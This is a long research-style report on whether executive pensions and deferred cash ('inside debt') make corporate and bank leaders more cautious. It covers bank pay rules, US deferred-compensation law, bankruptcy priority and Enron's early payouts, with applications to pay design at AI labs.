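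The finding on borrowing deserves the least weight because the company's debt is in the denominator of relative leverage. A company that borrows little will tend to have a chief executive with high relative leverage, so some negative relation between the two would appear even if pensions didn't influence anyone's decisions.

Li and colleagues also tried to improve the measure by allowing for the danger that the company would not pay. They multiplied relative leverage by:

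1 − (probability of default) × (1 − recovery rate)

With a 20 percent chance of default and a recovery rate of 40 percent, the multiplier is 0.88. The new measure predicted volatility barely better than the old one. It also lowers the scores of the chief executives whose claims are in most danger, which is odd because in theory they have the strongest reason to be careful. The comparison over time is more informative. The link between inside debt and low volatility became stronger during the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, as expected if executives worry more about their deferred pay when default looks more likely. But a crisis also widens the gap between prudent and reckless companies for many other reasons.

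### What investors expected

Researchers got a cleaner test in early 2007, when companies first reported their executives' inside debt. The reports disclosed what chief executives already held and didn't change anyone's pay, so a jump in prices should reflect the news itself. *Stockholder and Bondholder Reactions To Revelations of Large CEO Inside Debt Holdings* (Wei and Yermack, 2009) followed 231 non-financial companies and their 911 publicly traded bonds. The chief executives held an average of $9.5 million of inside debt, and 45 percent had a relative leverage above 1.

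Over the two days around each report, bonds gained relative to the market if the chief executive's relative leverage was above 1 and lost if it was below. Share prices showed no clear difference in this simple comparison, but in their fuller analysis, Wei and Yermack found that shares fell at companies where the holdings were large, and that both shares and bonds became less volatile. The published article, *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (Wei and Yermack, 2011), reports similar changes in the prices of default insurance and stock options.

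In the draft, Wei and Yermack also concluded that the combined value of shares and debt fell when holdings were large, so shareholders lost more than lenders gained. This suggests that investors expected the overcaution Jensen and Meckling had foreseen, with these chief executives turning down some good projects.

The timing supports the idea that investors were responding to the disclosures. A chief executive's relative leverage had no significant relation to the company's bond yields before March 2007. Afterwards, among companies where it exceeded 1, higher relative leverage was associated with lower yields, and the relation strengthened from month to month. Some of that strengthening may have had another cause. The data run to August 2007, when credit markets were already tightening, and investors may have begun to prefer conservatively run companies regardless of the disclosures. The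 same reports also contained new details about executives' stock, perks and severance pay, which may have affected yields too.

Even a perfect version of this test would measure only what investors believed. They may have been wrong about how chief executives would behave, or may have taken a large pension as a sign that its holder was already cautious.

### When companies froze their pensions

When pay changes, researchers can check whether behavior changes too. In *Does freezing a defined benefit pension plan affect firm risk?*, Choy, Lin and Officer (2014) studied companies that announced a hard freeze of their pension plans between 2002 and 2007. Under a hard freeze, employees keep the pension they have already earned but stop earning more.

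After the freezes, risk rose on every measure that Choy and colleagues used. Earnings and share prices became more variable, credit ratings fell and bond yields rose. Choy and colleagues also found that the companies borrowed more and moved spending from buildings and equipment toward research.

This is closer to an experiment than comparing different companies, because it compares each company with itself. But companies choose when to freeze their pensions. A company that is planning a riskier strategy, or running short of money, may freeze them as part of the same decision.

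A freeze also saves cash. *Pension Contributions and Firm Performance* (Phan and Hegde, 2013) found that freezes between 2001 and 2008 tended to reduce the drain on companies' cash and the pressure to borrow for required pension contributions. The savings could have paid for the additional research without any change in how executives felt about risk. They are a weaker explanation for why the companies in Choy and colleagues' sample borrowed more.

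The freezes may also have had little effect on executives' incentives. The frozen plans mainly cover ordinary workers, and they are backed by assets and, up to a limit, by government insurance. A chief executive whose plan is frozen keeps the existing claim and loses only its future growth, and that claim was already the best-protected part of their inside debt. This loss alone would be unlikely to make a whole company noticeably riskier, so the cash and strategy explanations seem at least as plausible as the incentive one.

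### Why the type of promise matters

If inside debt works by exposing executives to default, deferred pay that is well protected from default should have little effect. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts* (Anantharaman, Fang and Gong, 2014) tested this on loans that companies took out between 2006 and 2008. Lenders charged lower interest and imposed fewer conditions when the chief executive had more debt-like pay. The whole effect came from supplemental executive pensions. Ordinary pensions, which are partly funded and secured, had no similar effect, and neither did other deferred pay, which executives may be able to invest in shares or withdraw before they retire. Interest rates were also lower when the chief executive could not collect until after the loan was due.

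This is probably the best evidence for the theory. It also counts somewhat against the view that cautious executives choose debt-like pay. Companies mostly set pensions by formula, while executives usually choose whether to defer salary. If personal preference explained the results, voluntary deferral would have predicted easier loan terms at least as well as pensions did, but it didn't. Like the bond prices, though, loan terms reflect what lenders expected, not what chief executives went on to do.

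The value of voluntary deferred pay often varies with investment returns. The company typically keeps an account in the executive's name and credits it with the return on investments the executive picks from a menu, such as a bond fund or the company's own shares. The account remains an unsecured claim, but $1 million that follows the company's share price gives the executive much the same incentives as $1 million of shares. In one industry survey, 34 percent of companies offered their own shares on the menu in 2017.

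Companies don't disclose which investments their executives pick for their deferred pay. Cambrea, Colonnello and colleagues therefore looked at whether executives' deferred-pay accounts rose and fell with the share price at 969 American companies between 2006 and 2015 (*CEO Investment of Deferred Compensation Plans and Firm Performance*, 2019). In an earlier draft, *Abandon Ship* (2016), 189 of 779 chief executives had accounts that moved almost exactly in step with their company's shares.

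The link between returns on the shares and returns on the account weakened when companies got into difficulty. An extra 10 percentage points of return on the shares went with about 1.8 extra points on the account in healthy years, but only about 1.1 in years when the company's finances showed signs of distress. Withdrawals did not rise in those years, perhaps because unauthorized early withdrawals carry a 20 percent penalty tax and outsiders can see them. Executives therefore seem to have quietly moved their accounts out of company stock.

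It is less clear whether this makes them take more risk. An executive who switches from company shares to a bond fund avoids the fall in the share price, but the company still owes the balance and may fail to pay it. This makes the account more like ordinary debt, which should encourage caution. Cambrea and colleagues' model leads to the opposite conclusion because its chief executive can choose assets that pay off when the company fails, and can collect at least some of that payoff despite the failure. The account then works like insurance, which lets the executive take more risk.

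They tested this prediction in their 2016 draft. Among distressed companies, those whose chief executive's account no longer tracked the share price had riskier assets and paid higher spreads on their bonds. However, the researchers identified these accounts by how far the actual return differed from the return that the share price would predict. Large differences are more likely in turbulent years, when assets are riskier anyway, so the result may partly reflect how they built the measure. In the 2019 version, they treated testing risk-taking as beyond the paper's scope. The evidence that executives rearrange their accounts is much stronger than the evidence that doing so leads them to take more risk.

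Plain deferred cash avoids the problem, as long as the employee can't withdraw it early. Most deferred pay in American company data is more flexible, so the lack of an effect from these accounts is weak evidence of how a fixed promise would work.

### Research spending, dividends and cash

The findings on research spending conflict. Cassell and colleagues found that companies spent less on research when their chief executives held more inside debt. Sundaram and Yermack found that total investment, including research, fell as pensions grew, but the decline was not statistically significant and came from a small group of chief executives with the largest pensions. Kabir, Li and Veld-Merkoulova found that chief executives in Britain with larger pensions cut research only when they were close to retirement. According to the 2016 draft by Cambrea and colleagues, Lee, Murphy and colleagues found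 that risky investment rose with inside debt at companies that had trouble raising money, and rose more strongly when those companies were in distress.

Li and Zhao's survey of the field, *Inside debt and firm risk-taking* (2020), also reports conflicting results on dividends. Eisdorfer, Giaccotto and White found that companies paid out less when their chief executives held more inside debt, which fits the theory because cash left in the company protects creditors. Caliskan and Doukas found that such companies paid out more, and explained that dividends are a less risky use of money than new investment. If researchers can interpret both higher and lower dividends as caution, dividends are a poor test of whether inside debt makes people cautious. Cash reserves are somewhat more informative, because low reserves would be harder to interpret as caution. Liu, Mauer and Zhang found that American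 companies held more cash when their chief executives had more inside debt.

### Temperament, age and tax

A cautious person may prefer a job with a large pension and then run the company cautiously. A board that wants a steady leader may also both hire a cautious person and offer a large pension. Comparing the same chief executive at different times, as Sundaram and Yermack did, controls for lasting differences in temperament.

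This evidence does not fully account for age. A chief executive's pension grows more or less automatically over a career, and fastest in the last years, when they may also be becoming less willing to take on bold projects. Older chief executives may also cut research to raise short-term profits and their final bonuses. Either behavior would produce a link between large pensions and low risk, even if no chief executive considered the risk of default.

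Tax is the other main rival explanation. American executives pay no income tax on an unfunded pension until they receive the money, so a company may grant one only because it is a cheap way to pay. That would explain why executives have inside debt, but the debt could still influence them. Tax can also help researchers, because it changes how people are paid for reasons unrelated to their taste for risk. Anantharaman and colleagues used differences in state income tax as an instrument, and their results on loan terms still held.

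Li and Zhao studied how companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms on the London stock exchange, responded to two British tax reforms. In April 2006 the government began to limit tax relief to £215,000 of pension contributions a year and £1.5 million over a lifetime. In April 2011 it cut the annual limit from £255,000 to £50,000, although it had said in 2009 that the limit would not change for years. The companies replaced pensions with extra cash. They did this more after the second reform, and the chief executives with the largest pensions cut back on pensions the most.

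If pensions had been making these executives cautious, the companies where pensions shrank the most should have started taking more risk. Li and Zhao compared each company's average in the three years before a reform with its average in the three years after. They looked at research spending, capital investment, cash reserves and share volatility, and found no change that they could trace to pensions. None of their 12 estimates for research spending was statistically significant. One of the 12 for cash was significant, in the direction the theory predicts, but a single such result could easily be chance. They concluded that inside debt has no causal effect on risk-taking in Britain and that companies use it mainly to save tax.

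This challenge is serious because the government, not the companies, caused the change in pay, but it is not decisive. The comparison covered fewer than 100 companies, and chief executives held a traditional pension in only about a third of the observations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The three years before the second reform also included the financial crisis. The reforms mostly stopped new pensions from building up and left executives with what they had already earned.

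British pensions may not have been much at risk either. They usually have a fund behind them, and some executives moved their money out of their company's scheme. In 2006 Michael Geoghegan, a director of the bank HSBC, transferred a pension of £12.9 million to an independent scheme, and in 2014 the chief executive of InterContinental Hotels withdrew about £3 million at the age of 53. If the chief executives in the study could also move their money, the British result fits the American finding that only pensions exposed to default affect loan terms.

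The table sets out which rival explanations each design can answer.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same chief executive over time (Sundaram and Yermack) | Lasting differences in temperament | Growing caution with age |
| Prices when holdings became public (Wei and Yermack) | Differences between companies that investors already knew about | Whether investors were right |
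| Before and after a pension freeze (Choy and colleagues) | Lasting differences between companies | Why the company froze its pension |
| State income tax rates (Anantharaman and colleagues) | Cautious people choosing cautious pay | Other differences between states |
| British tax reforms (Li and Zhao) | Companies changing pay to suit their plans | Whether the pensions were at risk, and effects too small to detect |

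### Whether the estimates have held up

The basic American pattern has been stable. Li and colleagues reproduced the result on volatility with two more years of data, and Li and Zhao list more than 20 papers on inside debt, nearly all of which link it to lower risk or to policies that creditors like. Many of these papers use the same disclosures from 2006 onward and the same measure, with the company's own debt in the denominator, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, and another study with that design would add little.

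There is fairly good evidence that lenders offer better terms when a chief executive's pension is truly exposed to default. The evidence that inside debt causes companies to take less risk is weaker. Where researchers have found an effect on volatility without relying on doubtful instrumental variables, it is small.

All of these studies also concern chief executives, who have the most power over a company's risks. Wei and Yermack noted that inside debt is most common at large companies in slow-growing industries such as manufacturing, utilities and transportation, which have little in common with an AI lab.

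## Bank data: inside debt, the 2008 crisis and rules on deferred bonuses

Banks are a better test of the theory than manufacturers or utilities because they are funded mostly with borrowed money. At the 319 American banks in van Bekkum's *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2016), debts averaged 83 percent of the bank's total market value at the end of 2006. If such a bank's assets lose 17 percent of their value, shareholders are wiped out and creditors bear any further loss. The government insures deposits, so it may bear much of that further loss. A failing bank can also weaken other banks and cut off credit to its customers.

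The financial crisis that began in 2007 also hit nearly every bank at once, and few executives had expected it. The new disclosure rules let researchers see what each bank's managers held at the end of 2006 and then follow what happened to the bank.

### Inside debt before the crisis and losses during it

The median chief executive in van Bekkum's sample held $940,000 of inside debt, slightly more than the median holding of stock options. Between July 2007 and March 2009 the average bank's shares lost 53 percent, and their yearly volatility was about 80 percent, up from 23 percent in 2006. About 17 percent of the banks were taken over or left the stock exchange during this period. Van Bekkum included their final prices so the results would not be based only on banks that survived.

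Banks whose chief executives had higher relative leverage lost less, after adjusting for size, borrowing, profitability and other pay. Relative leverage varies so much between banks that an increase of one standard deviation means multiplying it by about nine. An increase of that size was associated with a loss about 8 percentage points smaller, and a doubling with a loss about 2.5 points smaller. Higher relative leverage was also associated with lower volatility. On the worst 5 percent of trading days, the average bank's shares fell by 11 percent, and the fall was about 0.6 points smaller with one standard deviation more relative leverage.

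The results for chief financial officers were similar. For chief executives, the relation was stronger at banks that borrowed more than the median, as the theory predicts, since those banks offer more chances to gamble at creditors' expense.

Banks with more inside debt also seem to have lent more carefully. Write-downs and loan-loss provisions averaged 3.3 percent of assets, and were about 0.8 percent of assets lower for each additional standard deviation of inside debt. In the first half of 2007, before the crisis, these banks also increased their use of repurchase agreements more slowly. These agreements are short-term loans backed by securities, and many banks got into trouble in 2008 because they could no longer renew them. The finding on repurchase agreements covers only 100 banks, but it is useful because managers made these borrowing decisions before anyone knew how the crisis would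 turn out.

Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2010), in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis*, looked at default more directly. They studied 371 institutions that held about 72 percent of the assets of all insured American banks, using a commercial estimate, based largely on share prices, of each bank's chance of defaulting within a year. The average chance rose from 0.13 percent at the end of 2006 to 3.21 percent two years later. Banks whose chief executives had one standard deviation more inside debt relative to equity had a chance of default 1.05 percentage points lower at the end of 2008. One standard deviation more bad loans in 2006 was associated with a chance 1.02 points higher.

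At 36 of these institutions, the main bank failed between 2008 and 2011. Failure was less likely where the chief executive had held more inside debt, and this result doesn't depend on estimates of default risk.

Shareholders benefited too, at least during the crisis. Bennett and colleagues found higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008 at banks with more inside debt, partly because those banks paid less interest and set aside less for bad loans. They compared inside debt to insurance, which costs shareholders something in good years. Van Bekkum's share price data fit that comparison, since banks with little inside debt had gained more than the others before the crisis and then lost more.

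Tung and Wang (2012), in *Bank CEOs, Inside Debt Compensation, and the Global Financial Crisis*, also linked inside debt held before the crisis to less risk-taking and better performance during it. Armitage, Hagendorff and King, in *Better Safe than Sorry*, found that when a chief executive with a lot of inside debt announced a takeover, wealth moved from the bank's shareholders to its creditors. After the deal, market measures of the bank's risk were lower, and so was the potential loss to taxpayers.

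The agreement between the three crisis studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they examined the same crisis and many of the same banks. Two of them also interpreted seemingly opposite results on fee income as signs of caution. Van Bekkum found that banks with more inside debt earned a smaller share of their income from fees, and considered this cautious because traditional lending brings steadier earnings. Bennett and colleagues found that such banks earned more from fees relative to their assets, and argued that managing customers' wealth is safer than lending. Both findings can be true because the studies measured fee income differently, but fee income is then weak evidence of whether inside debt makes bankers careful.

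### Whether inside debt caused the caution

Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that careful executives and banks may be more likely to choose inside debt, which would explain their main results just as well.

They found that in 2006 government examiners had given banks with more inside debt higher confidential ratings for capital, management, earnings and ability to withstand market shocks, although the rules did not require examiners to consider the chief executive's holdings. These banks were therefore probably safer before the crisis, not just luckier during it, but the ratings don't show why they were safer.

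The most plausible rival explanation is the type of business. A long-established local bank might give its managers a pension, take local deposits and keep the loans it makes. A young, fast-growing mortgage lender might pay in stock and depend on short-term borrowing. The local bank would have come through 2008 in better shape even if pensions had no effect on its managers' decisions. Van Bekkum, and separately Bennett and colleagues, adjusted for many such differences, but they compared different banks at one point in time, so they could not rule out other lasting differences between the banks.

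Both studies also used executives' age as an instrument for inside debt, which fails if older people run banks more cautiously anyway. Van Bekkum argued that age could raise or lower risk-taking, since an older banker may have more experience but less training in modern risk management. In Van Bekkum's results using age, the estimated effect of chief executives' inside debt on share losses was about the same size as before but less certain, and the effects on volatility and worst-day losses were no longer statistically significant. The estimates for financial officers were larger but imprecise. Bennett and colleagues added state income tax rates as an instrument and still found a significant effect on default risk.

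The small size of the holdings is another reason for doubt. Chief executives in Bennett and colleagues' sample had an average of $3 million in inside debt and $41 million in shares and options. The average executive's ratio of inside debt to equity was 0.37, while the average bank's ratio of debt to equity was 5.34, which implies a relative leverage of about 0.07. Under the theory, an executive with that relative leverage should refuse a gamble only if shareholders stand to gain less than 7 cents for every dollar that creditors lose. Van Bekkum reported a higher median relative leverage of 0.34, but left out deposits, which make up most of what a typical bank owes.

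Holdings this small should have deterred only the most wasteful gambles. Either bankers respond to inside debt far more strongly than the theory implies, or inside debt is partly a sign that a bank was careful for other reasons. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result.

Bennett and colleagues found no relation between inside debt and default risk at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They suggested that chief executives there earn so much that small differences in inside debt don't matter to them. The executives may instead have expected a government rescue, in which case their deferred pay was never in much danger. There were also few banks of that size, so a real effect could have been hard to detect.

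### Why large shareholdings did not protect banks

After the 2008 crisis, many people blamed bankers for having too little at stake in their banks' long-term results. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on 95 large American banks. They found that at the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay.

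Banks did worse if their chief executive stood to gain more dollars from a 1 percent rise in the share price. An increase of one standard deviation in that gain was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, and with a return on equity 10.5 points lower. The fraction of the bank that the chief executive owned had no clear relation to share returns, so the dollar figure may partly reflect something else about banks with very rich chief executives. But the data showed no sign that larger shareholdings had protected banks.

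The chief executives do not seem to have seen the crisis coming. More than three quarters reported no sales of their shares in 2007 or 2008. They lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares over those two years, with a median loss of $5.1 million. Some may have used private contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the share price, which would make their true losses smaller. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that these executives had taken risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders.

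This is a problem for deferred cash as well. Someone who thinks the bank cannot fail has no reason to worry about losing deferred cash if it does. Inside debt could still have helped if it made executives more cautious in general, even if they did not foresee a crisis. The slower pre-crisis growth in short-term borrowing that van Bekkum found is consistent with that.

Bennett and colleagues also found that measures of the chief executive's exposure to the share price and its volatility helped to predict default risk when used alone, but not once inside debt was included in the analysis. A large shareholding may therefore have done the most harm where the executive had little inside debt to offset it.

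The evidence on staff below the chief executive is more limited. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no relation between a bank's performance and the share incentives of its next four best-paid executives. Van Bekkum did find a relation for the inside debt of chief financial officers, who directly control how a bank borrows. We can't infer much about ordinary employees from either result.

### Proposals to put bankers' deferred pay at risk

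In 2010 the Squam Lake Working Group, fifteen academics who had first met in the autumn of 2008, proposed using deferred pay to prevent another crisis. *Regulation of Executive Compensation in Financial Services* recommended that regulators make large financial firms hold back part of senior managers' pay as a fixed sum. The group did not want this pay held in shares, because shares gain value when gambles succeed.

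They added a condition that ordinary deferred cash lacks. Managers would lose the money if the government rescued the firm, even if it never went bankrupt. A rescued bank usually keeps paying its debts, so without this condition its managers would collect their deferred cash in full while taxpayers bore the losses. Governments can sometimes cancel such pay during a rescue, as Switzerland did with some awards at Credit Suisse in 2023, but a term agreed in advance makes the threat clearer.

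In a later version, the trigger was a fall in the bank's capital ratio (roughly, shareholders' money as a percentage of the bank's assets) below a threshold. Employees would lose their deferred pay while the bank might still be saved, so they would have a reason to raise new capital early. If a bank holds back 20 percent of a banker's $1 million annual pay for five years, the banker eventually has $1 million at stake and would lose all of it the first time the ratio fell below the threshold.

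Under that all-or-nothing design, a manager whose bank is about to breach the threshold may gamble to avoid it, which is the weakness Edmans and Liu identified in solvency bonuses.

In an October 2014 speech, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed treating part of bankers' deferred pay as a "performance bond", mainly to deter misconduct. If the authorities fined the bank, much of the fine would come out of this pool, and shareholders would pay the rest. Dudley suggested deferring this pay for as long as a decade because wrongdoing can take years to emerge and the legal process then takes more time. Everyone in the pool would lose money because of a colleague's misconduct, so they would all have a reason to stop it or report it early.

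| Proposal | How long the pay is at risk | What triggers the loss | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squam Lake Working Group, 2010 | Several years | Bankruptcy or an extraordinary government rescue | Senior managers |
| The group's later version | About five years | Capital ratio below a set level | Employees who can affect the firm's survival |
| Dudley, 2014 | Up to ten years | A large fine | Senior managers and major risk-takers, as a group |

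Dudley's bond would differ from a creditor's claim, because a healthy bank could pay a large fine without endangering its lenders. It is closer to malus, except that the authorities rather than the employer decide whether something has gone wrong. Its main drawback is that innocent people lose money. A trader in New York could lose years of deferred pay because of fraud in a London office that they had no way of noticing. Colleagues might also help hide misconduct, since reporting it could cost them all money.

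Mehran and Tracy (2016), both then at the New York Fed, argued more broadly in *Deferred Cash Compensation* that deferred cash could make the financial system more stable. They concluded from the crisis that running a firm for its shareholders can conflict with the public interest, particularly when the firm has a government safety net. On that view, a pay plan that shareholders dislike may still be worth having. The usual argument for inside debt is instead that shareholders adopt it because lenders then offer the firm cheaper loans.

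### What happened when deferral became compulsory

By 2010, American regulators were working with banks to improve risk management and defer more pay, according to *Executive Compensation Oversight after the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection*, congressional testimony published by Brookings. Britain and the European Union went further and made deferral compulsory. Under EU rules that took effect in 2011, banks had to defer at least 40 percent of a major risk-taker's bonus for three to five years, or at least 60 percent if the bonus was very large.

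These rules required banks to pay at least half of a bonus in shares or similar instruments, and to be able to cancel deferred awards after misconduct or serious failures of risk management. The rules therefore did not make bankers creditors, and any effect on behavior could have come from the delay, the shares or the threat of cancellation.

Kleymenova and Tuna compared British banks with British companies not subject to the pay rules. After the rules took effect, risk at the banks fell relative to the other companies, but more of the banks' chief executives left voluntarily. The fall in risk is encouraging, but it is hard to attribute to the pay rules alone, because regulators also raised capital requirements and tightened supervision in the same years. The departures are easier to connect to the rules, although running a bank had become less attractive for other reasons too.

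The best-known effect on fixed pay came from a different rule, the EU's limit on bonuses. From 2014, bonuses could not exceed one year's fixed pay, or two years' with shareholders' approval. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that banks made up for the limit by raising executives' fixed pay, and found no sign that the banks took less risk. More executives left, but mainly chief executives of poorly performing banks. Britain abolished its limit in 2023.

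This evidence concerns a cap, but it also suggests how banks could avoid compulsory deferral. A bank that must defer bonuses can pay higher salaries instead, and it can't cancel salary it has already paid. Laboratory tests of bonus rules can separate the effect of a cap from that of a delay, which is difficult with real banks because the rules overlapped.

Britain eventually made its most senior bankers wait up to eight years for their full bonuses, longer than the EU did. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British banks, cut that to four years. They also let payments begin after one year instead of three. The regulators said the old rules were stricter than those in other financial centers and made it harder for British banks to compete for staff. They thought the shorter period would still discourage reckless risk-taking.

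That decision shows that the drawbacks of making people wait for their pay matter even when every bank in the country has to follow the same rule, though it doesn't show that long deferral had failed to reduce risk. If only one AI lab deferred pay, it would have a harder time, because its researchers could avoid the wait by moving to a competitor.

### How far banks resemble AI labs

Banks and AI labs can both make decisions that benefit shareholders but harm people outside the company. People at an AI lab may also misjudge an unfamiliar danger, as bank executives did before 2008. And a government might rescue a leading lab because it considers the lab too important to lose. If staff expected a rescue, deferred cash would do little to restrain them unless the contract canceled it in that event, as in the Squam Lake proposal.

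The bank results may not carry over to AI labs, even if inside debt did make bankers more careful. A bank does most of its harm to outsiders by becoming unable to pay its debts, so a banker who protects creditors also protects depositors and taxpayers. An AI lab could release a model that helps someone carry out a serious attack and still pay all its debts, and its staff would then lose none of their deferred cash.

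Banks also operate much closer to insolvency. A company funded mostly by shareholders can lose most of its value before its creditors lose anything, so its employees face a weaker threat of losing their deferred cash.

Bank regulators also have the capital ratio, which banks report every quarter and which falls as a bank nears failure. It is an imperfect measure, but a contract can refer to it. AI labs have no agreed measure of how close they are to causing serious harm, so a lab copying the later Squam Lake plan would first have to decide what should trigger the loss of deferred pay.

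## Law and case records: whether deferred pay is really lost when a firm fails

Lenders seem to believe that a pension makes a chief executive careful only if the executive could lose it in a default. US law mostly determines whether staff at an AI lab could lose deferred pay in the same way, because the largest labs are American. The law lets an employer leave deferred pay unprotected if the employer goes bankrupt, but it restricts who can have such pay and when the employer can pay it out. People whose deferred pay was legally at risk have sometimes received it anyway.

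### Why pension law limits unfunded plans to a few people

An ordinary American company pension largely survives the employer's bankruptcy. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires employers to put pension money into a trust that their creditors cannot reach, but an unfunded plan has no such trust.

ERISA generally allows unfunded pension plans, which lawyers call top-hat plans, only for a "select group of management or highly compensated employees". The Labor Department's reasoning is that senior people have enough bargaining power to look after themselves. In testimony about Enron, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (2003), a committee of the US Congress, noted that nobody has defined this group precisely and that "highly compensated" has a different meaning in ERISA than in the tax code. The difference matters for AI labs because nearly every AI researcher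 would pass the tax code's threshold of about $160,000 a year.

Courts look at what share of the workforce a plan covers and how its members' pay compares with their colleagues'. In 2000 a federal appeals court accepted a plan that a bank had offered to about 15 percent of its employees, but said this was at or near the limit. At a lab the size of Anthropic, 15 percent would be roughly 800 people, which is enough to cover the leadership and many senior researchers but probably not most of the technical staff.

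A lab that included every employee in its deferred pay plan would take a serious legal risk. The benefits lawyer Gulia (2025) pointed out in *DOL Advisory Opinion 2025-03A*, an online discussion among practitioners, that ERISA's funding and vesting rules apply if a plan counts as a pension plan and isn't sufficiently limited to a select group. The lab would then have to put the money in trust, and its staff would have no reason to worry about losing it if the lab failed.

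### The exception for bonuses

A lab might avoid this problem by paying a deferred bonus instead of a pension. ERISA defines a pension plan as one that provides retirement income or defers employees' income until they leave the job or later. A Labor Department regulation excludes bonuses for work performed, unless the employer systematically defers them until employees leave or uses them to provide retirement income.

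The U.S. Department of Labor's *Advisory Opinion 2025-03A* (2025) applied these rules to the bank Morgan Stanley. Its financial advisers receive 1.5 to 15.5 percent of their incentive pay as deferred awards. A quarter of each award is stock that vests after four years, and the rest is cash that vests after six. The cash is an unsecured promise whose value follows investments the adviser picks. Advisers who resign before vesting generally lose the award, but those who retire, lose their jobs through no fault of their own or leave for a few other reasons can still collect it.

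The department concluded that this was a bonus program, not a pension plan. The bank pays on a set date rather than when someone leaves, and it tells advisers every year that the awards are not retirement income. Also, 85.3 percent of the money from cash awards granted from 2009 to 2017 went to current employees, and the rest went to former ones.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and at least one judge had already taken the opposite view. According to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch Pay Plans Land in Legal Spotlight*, a federal judge sent a dispute over the program to arbitration but said ERISA applied, because the program let people receive pay after their employment ended. The awards depended partly on the revenue each adviser brought in, so the court regarded them as commissions, not bonuses, according to an article excerpted by BenefitsLink (2025). Hundreds of former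 advisers have used arbitration to seek pay they forfeited.

In October 2025 a group of them sued to have the opinion withdrawn, the law firm Miller & Chevalier reported. The government asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2026, arguing that the opinion was not a final decision and had not harmed the plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOL Seeks to Toss Suit Over Advisory Opinion on Morgan Stanley* (2026).

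A lab could copy the Morgan Stanley design, and its staff would still be unsecured creditors. It would have more trouble with a promise that vests immediately and pays out five years later, because many of the recipients would have left by then. If 10 percent of staff leave each year, 41 percent of the payments would go to former employees, nearly three times the figure at Morgan Stanley. The lab could argue that its payment date had nothing to do with when people left, but the department based its view partly on the low share of payments that went to former employees.

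Making people forfeit the award when they resign solves the legal problem, but an employee who resigned over a safety dispute would lose the deferred pay. Morgan Stanley also cancels awards if advisers disparage the firm before the payment date. The department expressed no view on whether this term was reasonable. A lab that copied it would discourage former staff from warning the public about its models.

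State law may also create difficulties for a bonus program outside ERISA, because ERISA overrides most state rules only for the plans it covers. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has strict rules on when employers must pay earned wages.

### Payment dates, early withdrawal and rabbi trusts

Employees who see trouble coming will want their money early, but Section 409A of the US tax code, which Congress passed in 2004 after Enron's collapse, makes early payment expensive. A deferred pay plan must specify in advance when it will pay. This can be on a fixed date or schedule, or when the employee leaves, dies, becomes disabled or has an unforeseeable personal emergency, or when someone takes over the company. Employees can postpone a payment under certain conditions, but they generally can't bring it forward.

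If a plan breaks these rules, the employee immediately owes income tax on the vested pay in it, plus an additional 20 percent tax and interest. If the plan's written terms allow early withdrawal, the penalty can apply even to employees who never withdrew anything. A large employer is therefore unlikely to offer early withdrawal openly.

The rules also limit when an employer can end its plan and pay everyone early. A healthy company may do so, but it must end all similar plans, wait a year before making the extra payments and start no new plan of that kind for three years. It can't end the plan in response to worsening finances. Once a company has borrowed money, these limits make it harder for shareholders to undo pay that encourages caution.

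Section 409A generally doesn't apply to awards paid soon after they vest, such as most of Morgan Stanley's. An employer could therefore let such an award vest early and pay it at once without triggering the section's penalty tax. A lab that chose this design to stay outside ERISA would have to rule out early payment in the contract.

Some employers hold money for deferred pay in a rabbi trust, named after a 1980 tax ruling on an arrangement for a rabbi. The employer usually can't take the money back for other purposes, but its creditors can claim it if the employer becomes insolvent. The trust therefore protects employees mainly against a new owner or management that refuses to pay. This may give employees a stronger incentive to be careful, because insolvency becomes the main reason they might not get paid. Section 409A also penalizes trusts held abroad, and plans that reserve money for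 employees when the employer's finances weaken.

### How deferred pay ranks in bankruptcy

In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders have first claim on the assets pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by priority claims such as recent wages, and then general unsecured claims. Each employee has priority for up to $17,150 of pay earned in the 180 days before the filing. Deferred pay earned earlier usually ranks with the claims of suppliers and ordinary bondholders.

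The table shows what an engineer might receive if the company can pay priority claims in full and unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar.

| What the company owes the engineer | Rank | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| First $17,150 of last month's $20,000 salary | Priority | $17,150 |
| Remaining $2,850 of that salary | General unsecured | $855 |
| $100,000 of deferred cash earned three years ago | General unsecured | $30,000 |
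| Unpaid stock units once worth $100,000 | With shareholders | $0 |

The last row is based on a 2017 appeals court decision on the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers. Former employees claimed cash for stock units that had not yet turned into shares, and the court ranked their claims with those of shareholders. Plain deferred cash has the clearest position. Deferred pay that follows the share price could be treated like the stock units. The rule the court applied also covers bonds, so a promise that follows the price of a company's bonds might rank below the bonds themselves.

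### How some Enron executives got out early

Enron, which went bankrupt on 2 December 2001, had two main plans that let executives postpone part of their pay. Enron's 200 highest-paid employees deferred more than $150 million between 1998 and 2001, according to the Joint Committee's staff. The plans were unsecured, so members should have lost most of their money along with Enron's other creditors.

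But members could ask for their money at any time if they gave up 10 percent of it and stayed out of the plan for at least three years. In Enron's last weeks, 211 people asked to withdraw their money. Greg Whalley, a senior executive who had just become the sole member of the main plan's committee, decided which of that plan's participants would get paid. Between 30 October and 29 November, about 127 people received more than $53 million, an average of about $420,000 each.

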